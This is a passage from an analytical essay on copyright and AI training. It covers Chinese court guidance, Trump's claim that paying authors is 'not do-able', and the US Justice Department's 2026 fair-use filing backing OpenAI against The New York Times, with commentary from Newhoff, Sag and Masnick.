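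The disagreement in Beijing closely resembles the American one. An (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, summarised both positions from a commentary by court officials. Supporters of free training argued that it resembles human learning, rarely reproduces the works, and would become very expensive if developers had to find and pay every owner. Opponents answered that models can reproduce works or generate competing ones, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the existing fair use provisions do not permit training.

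The court did rule that once an owner shows that a model has produced something substantially similar to a protected work, a developer who denies infringement must provide evidence of where the training data came from and how the training worked. In Washington, the AI Progress coalition had opposed disclosure rules, arguing in part that they would expose trade secrets to foreign competitors. Chinese developers now face a disclosure rule, though only when an owner sues.

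The judges were more generous to developers on personal data. According to the People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), training on personal information that is already lawfully public generally does not infringe a person's rights if the use stays within reasonable limits and the person has not refused. The court chose not to give developers similar protection for copyrighted works.

Lower courts have reached different results on different facts. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the Hangzhou Internet Court treated training as fair use in a case over Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, and refused to order the data deleted. The law firm CMS, in *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, called this the first such judgment in China and said the court favoured a lenient standard for training and a stricter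 one for a model's output.

In November 2025 a Shanghai court ruled against a user who had trained a small add-on to an image model to draw Medusa, a character from a popular cartoon, for commercial purposes. The user infringed copyright both during the training and by publishing the results, according to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. A higher court upheld what appears to be the same ruling and cleared the platform operator, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026). One person copying one character is very different from a company training a language model on millions of works, so the two cases together suggest that Chinese developers face less legal risk than the statute alone would imply. The potential damages are also smaller. When losses are hard to calculate, Chinese courts can award at most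 five million yuan, roughly $700,000, while American statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each work.

Chinese developers' conduct may matter more than the law. According to *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright*, an article in Tech Policy Press, DeepSeek trained extensively on "shadow libraries", online collections that include pirated books, while American firms, with some exceptions, avoided such material for fear of liability. The exceptions are important, since *Bartz* and *Kadrey* showed that Anthropic and Meta had both downloaded pirated books in bulk. Leading developers in both countries seem to have used much the same material, and the main difference is that American authors have been able to make one of these developers pay for it.

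Foreign copyright owners have some influence over Chinese companies that want customers abroad. A column in the Washington Examiner recounts that after a few American studios sent legal threats to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, the company delayed the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance and hurried to add content filters. Copyright owners would not have that influence over a Chinese developer that built a model only for domestic or military use.

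OpenAI's forecast is therefore fairly plausible about Chinese practice, though not about Chinese law. Access to data has not put China ahead so far. Grant cited a RAND study projecting that China would close the gap on AI benchmarks in 2025, but in December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. That lag doesn't show what would happen if American developers could no longer rely on fair use, because they had won on the question of training in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

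### Whether free training imitates the CCP

Newhoff's last objection is that Americans who use authors' works as "mere fodder for the machine" are copying the CCP rather than beating it, as he wrote on The Illusion of More in April. In July he wrote that there was no virtue in beating the CCP by becoming like it, so his objection would apply even if free training did help the United States win.

He mixed this argument with attacks on the Trump administration, which he accused of violating the First Amendment and copying the propaganda of America's adversaries. He also asserted, without citing a poll, that more Americans feared becoming like the CCP than losing to it. Those charges may explain why he distrusted the people who invoked national security, but whether unlicensed training is wrong does not depend on who is president.

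Hugh Stephens, a former Canadian diplomat and Time Warner executive who blogs about copyright, made the argument with much less invective. In *Should We Throw Copyright Under the Bus to Compete with China on AI?* (2025), he compared OpenAI's position to legalising patent theft at home because patent infringement is widespread in China. He acknowledged that Chinese courts now protected intellectual property much more firmly, but described China as a "rule by law" state, where the law is whatever the Party leadership decides at a given moment.

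His description helps show where Newhoff goes wrong about fair use. Authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* argued before judges whom the president cannot dismiss and who gave reasons that a higher court could review. A finding of fair use by such a court means that copyright did not cover the disputed copying, not that the government ignored the authors' rights. In China, the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) says that the new guidance carries out the Party leadership's decisions and is meant to keep AI rulings in the "correct political direction". Sag expected that if the Party came to see copyright as an obstacle to its AI ambitions, Chinese law would change "almost instantaneously", and probably retroactively. Developers in the two countries could end up equally free to train, but only the Americans would have had to persuade an independent court.

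Newhoff's comparison fits Meta's request for an executive order better, because such an order would have put political pressure on judges while they were still weighing the evidence. It would fit an act of Congress less well, because legislators would have to debate the act in public and answer to voters. But an act that also excused past copying would be closer to what Sag expected of the Party.

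Supporters of the security argument can also say that authors have a stake in who wins. An article in Just Security warned after the June 2025 rulings that hasty judgments could cede to Beijing leadership in AI and the power to shape future intellectual property norms. Authors might then have even less protection than under an American fair use rule. That is a reason to keep the United States ahead, but it supports training without payment only if paying authors would make the country lose its lead.

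## Trump's remarks on paying for what AI learns, and the government's court filing

President Trump has said that it would. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, he told an AI summit that the country could not have a successful AI programme if developers paid for everything their models learned from. TheWrap's *Trump Says It Is 'Not Do-able' for AI Companies to Pay* quoted his remarks at length. They contain three claims:

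1. A model learns as a reader does. "When a person reads a book or an article, you've gained great knowledge," Trump said, and doing so neither violates copyright nor obliges the reader to make deals with publishers.
2. Paying is impractical. He said that companies could not pay for "every single article, book or whatever you've studied", because "it's not do-able".
3. Chinese developers do not pay. "You just can't do it. China's not doing it."

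Trump accepted that "you can't copy or plagiarize an article", but otherwise wanted AI to draw on the "pool of knowledge" without "the complexity of contract negotiations".

The plan does not address copyright, and officials said afterwards that the courts should decide the question. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the Association of American Publishers at first responded positively to the plan, before Trump's comments. Trump's speech did not change the law or bind any judge, but he made his position clear to the industry.

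### Newhoff's reply to the plan

Newhoff's 26 July post on The Illusion of More, *America's AI Action Plan*, discusses the plan, not the speech. He thought most of the plan's stated goals were innocuous and irrelevant, because AI would benefit Americans only with guardrails and oversight, which the country lacked. He blamed this on companies that put profit before the public, an administration with "no credibility about anything", and a Congress that had been promising for eight years to rein in the technology industry.

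His main example was medical imaging, where he thought it reasonable to expect that AI would soon read scans better than radiologists. But he feared that without public oversight, one or two companies would end up controlling essential services. He called this prospect "technological feudalism" and thought it would undermine the plan's aim to "beat China". He also accused the White House of "behaving exactly like China" while claiming to protect American values.

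This argument is more about the value of winning than about who will win. A country with weak oversight could still build the most capable models, and Newhoff gives no reason to think that guardrails would make American developers faster. He does give a reason to doubt that ordinary Americans would benefit from a victory, which matters when a government asks one group of them to give up income for it.

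Newhoff is not known to have responded to Trump's copyright remarks or the Justice Department's later filing, so applying his earlier arguments to them is inference.

### Readers, models and copies

Trump's comparison leaves out the copying that AI developers do, which the government's own lawyers acknowledged in September 2026 when they described how training works. Copyright regulates copying, but it gives authors no exclusive right over reading, and someone who reads a library book doesn't copy it.

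Charlesworth (2025) also objects to the comparison on technical grounds, arguing that AI systems do not learn or reason as people do, that they use an algorithmic process to store the works they are trained on, and that their output is a function of the copied material. Courts have disagreed about whether models store works. But even if Charlesworth were wrong, Trump's comparison would not account for the copying, because a machine that learned exactly as a person does would still have needed the copies.

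The comparison is more useful as an argument about purpose. Anyone is free to take facts, ideas and general features of style from a book, and a developer that copies books only to extract these has a stronger case on the first fair use factor. Judge Alsup accepted a similar argument in *Bartz*. But this is a reason to excuse the copying, and a court still has to weigh it against the other factors.

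### What payment would cost

"Not do-able" could mean that the works would cost too much or that negotiating for them would take too much work. On price, the largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors to settle *Bartz*, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. When Anthropic settled in September 2025, the sum was nearly a third of the $5 billion in revenue that it expected over the following year and more than a tenth of the $13 billion that it had just raised from investors, according to Fortune (2025). The Associated Press (2026) reported that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement in July 2026. Several objectors have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

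So a well-funded developer could pay authors a very large sum. But *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, explains that the money is for books Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries. A licence to train on a lawfully bought book might cost much less.

If an average book has 130,000 tokens, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are equivalent to about 115 million books, which would cost about $346 billion at the same rate of $3,000 each. That is more than Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together planned to invest in 2025. The actual cost would be far lower, because few web pages are worth as much per word as a book. Still, Trump is right that no developer could pay for every work at anything like that rate, though this doesn't mean developers can't pay for any.

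The number of owners may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Sag accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does at ASCAP, the American society that licenses music for songwriters. But he thinks it "simply won't scale into the billions". Developers do pay for some material. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) described multiyear, seven-figure deals between AI companies and news organisations.

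Both sides have since taken this dispute to court. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that licences which grant access or avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market for training. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the same judge that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist". The two may be describing the same contracts. A publisher that sells OpenAI a live feed of paywalled articles is providing something OpenAI could not get through fair use, but a licence to train on articles already open to everyone covers what OpenAI says it can use for free. The terms would show which kind of deal is common, but the companies seldom publish them.

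Copyright owners also say that data is the only cost AI companies object to. Sulzberger, in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*, lists talent, computing infrastructure, energy and data as the essentials of AI and notes that the companies routinely pay for the first three. This is a good answer to the complaint about price, but a weaker one to the complaint about negotiation, because a developer can buy its chips from a few suppliers but would have to find millions of authors.

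News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and the publisher HarperCollins, appealed to Trump as an author. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in August 2025 that AI companies were consuming the president's own books, so *The Art of the Deal* had become "The Art of the Steal". By then, News Corp had already licensed its journalism to OpenAI.

Trump's third claim is roughly right about Chinese practice, though Chinese law gives developers no general right to train for free. It adds little to his second claim, because if American companies can afford to pay, China's failure to pay is an annoyance for them but not a reason to stop paying.

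### Opposition from Trump's own side

In December 2025, thirteen conservatives, including the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the strategist Mike Davis, wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Raw Story's *Top right-wing allies beg Trump to ditch 'un-American and absurd' policy* reports that they asked the administration to revise its stance on fair use. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had warned that without fair use American firms "would be crippled" in the race with China. The signatories wanted to win that race "the American way", which for them included protecting creators, according to a *New York Post* report quoted by the ethics blogger Currier.

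The people making this argument share almost none of Newhoff's politics, but it is close to his objection that America should not beat the CCP by becoming like it. They also used an economic argument that he had made in March. Their letter credited copyright-based industries with more than $2 trillion of American GDP, and Newhoff had put the core copyright industries at 7.66 per cent of GDP on The Illusion of More. Neither figure measures how much of that output unpaid training would destroy. But they show that the government would be favouring one large American industry over another, which talk of a race with China tends to hide.

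In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a group that large technology companies support, asked Trump to have the Justice Department intervene in the AI copyright suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). It wanted the department to oppose large classes of plaintiffs and heavy statutory damages.

### The Justice Department's security argument

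On 1 September 2026 the department went further and backed OpenAI on fair use itself, filing a statement of interest in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined suits of *The New York Times*, other publishers and book authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. This appears to have been the federal government's first filing in the suits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

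The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) opens by citing a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that failing to adopt and integrate AI "could hinder national security". The department's lawyers gave intelligence analysis, weapon systems and battlefield targeting as examples of AI's uses. They concluded, without naming China, that legal rules which make it "significantly more difficult to develop a robust AI industry" threaten national security and favour adversaries "who are not so encumbered".

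The lawyers did not support their conclusion well enough. The warning they quoted is about adopting AI, and a government can adopt a model whose developer paid for its training data. They also did not estimate how much a duty to pay would slow American developers, and neither did OpenAI in its March 2025 submission.

Security comes up only once in the legal argument that follows, in a sentence about public benefits. The lawyers wrote that language models can help security officials draw inferences from facts "such as those conveyed in New York Times articles". This does connect the disputed works to intelligence work, which Newhoff had denied was possible. But copyright does not protect facts, and an intelligence agency can already get them by subscribing to the newspaper.

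### Its legal argument

The government's lawyers distinguished between acquiring the works, training on them, and generating outputs, and they defended only the training. Their argument therefore offers little help to a developer accused of downloading pirated books.

They called training "extraordinarily transformative" because a newspaper article is meant to inform or entertain readers, while a developer copies it to build a tool that learns statistical patterns in language. They argued that if a model later reproduces an article, a court should judge that output separately from the training.

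On market harm, the lawyers attacked Judge Chhabria's "market dilution" theory in *Kadrey*, which holds that a flood of competing works could defeat fair use. They pointed out that he had developed it without briefing from the parties, in remarks that did not decide the case. They argued that the fourth factor covers only works that substitute for an author's protected expression, and that nobody owns a genre. They gave the example of the novelist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. By Chhabria's logic, they wrote, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

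Didion is a better example than Trump's reader, because she did make copies. But she produced only one writer's output, and Chhabria was concerned about how quickly a model can produce competing work, and how much. The lawyers replied that a new technology does not justify rewriting copyright principles, and that any such change is for "the People and their elected representatives". Newhoff had used the same reasoning to argue against an exemption for AI companies.

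Sag agrees with most of the filing but thinks it separates training from outputs too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories with J. K. Rowling's characters and plots. He writes that it would be "extraordinarily artificial" to treat those stories as irrelevant to why the developer copied the novels. He would analyse training and outputs separately but consider how a developer handles outputs when judging the training. That seems right, and it would do OpenAI little harm if its models rarely reproduce articles in ordinary use.

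The department declared a strong interest in the court's "rejecting any argument that training LLMs on copyrighted texts violates copyright law", though it ended by acknowledging that fair use depends on the facts of each case. Newhoff's phrase "blanket exemption" seems to fit that declaration better than it fitted Rebecca Grant's article.

### Its neutrality on licensing

Trump had said that paying was not doable, but the US Department of Justice, in a footnote, took "no position on whether a licensing regime would be financially or logistically feasible". It claimed only that compulsory payment would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage, whether or not it threatened the industry's existence. This claim is much easier to defend than OpenAI's warning that the race would be over, but it gives a judge less reason to depart from the ordinary rules. The filing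 also cites the president's legislative proposals of March 2026, which encourage Congress to consider collective licensing but leave open when developers would need a licence. The White House would have had little reason to suggest collective licensing if it were sure that licensing was impossible.

The department also argued that requiring licences could hurt competition, because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them and the fees would go mainly to established media companies with large archives. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt and has long defended fair use, considers this the decisive issue. In Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, he wrote that a ruling against OpenAI would entrench the biggest developers and wipe out the rest, especially those that release open models. He argued that it would also endanger search engines,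 book scanning and research that depends on text and data mining.

Masnick called the security argument "pretty weak" and unnecessary, because the fair use analysis stands without it. Newhoff agrees with him on that point, though they disagree about almost everything else in copyright. Masnick also feared that judges would discount a sound brief because the department had lost its credibility in other cases. He cited Mike Davis's public demand that the department withdraw the filing as a sign that it was not simply a favour to Trump's technology allies.

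Masnick's prediction about competition is plausible if each developer negotiates its own licenses. It is less plausible under collective licensing with fees that rise with revenue, because a small developer could pay very little. The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, sided with the news publishers and argued that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026).

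*The New York Times* accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators. The newspaper's spokesman, Graham James, said AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

### The OpenAI case and Newhoff's prediction

Three days after the government's filing, OpenAI submitted its arguments for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that the *Times* wants Judge Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, rather than the recent trial court rulings on AI. In October the news organisations asked him not to rule that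 training on their articles is fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

By Kang's account, outside groups and individuals sent the judge 56 briefs, probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Of these, 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 supported neither side. On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that supported it, including the government's. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company mentioned none from the other side. OpenAI also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which thinks that training was probably fair but that ChatGPT's fetching of web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably is not.

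The publishers claim rights to 10.8 million works. If they won and the court counted every work separately, the ordinary minimum statutory damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. Judge Stein does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

In March 2025 Newhoff guessed that OpenAI wanted someone in the administration to repeat its security argument, and the Justice Department has now done so. This was a fairly safe guess, since OpenAI had asked the government to weigh in. The filing doesn't prove that OpenAI supplied the idea, because the department cited Trump's executive order of January 2025, which had already linked AI dominance to national security. OpenAI added the connection to fair use, and the department made the same connection in court about eighteen months later.

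Judges have so far shown little sign of becoming reluctant to rule against AI developers, the other effect that Newhoff thought OpenAI wanted. Ross cited the government's statement to the Third Circuit and lost within the month. Sag would be surprised if a court cited national security as its reason for interpreting section 107 in a particular way, but not if judges considered it "below the surface". If they do, Newhoff's guess will be hard to check. If Judge Stein rules for OpenAI on the ordinary four factors, his opinion could read the same whether or not the government's warning influenced him.
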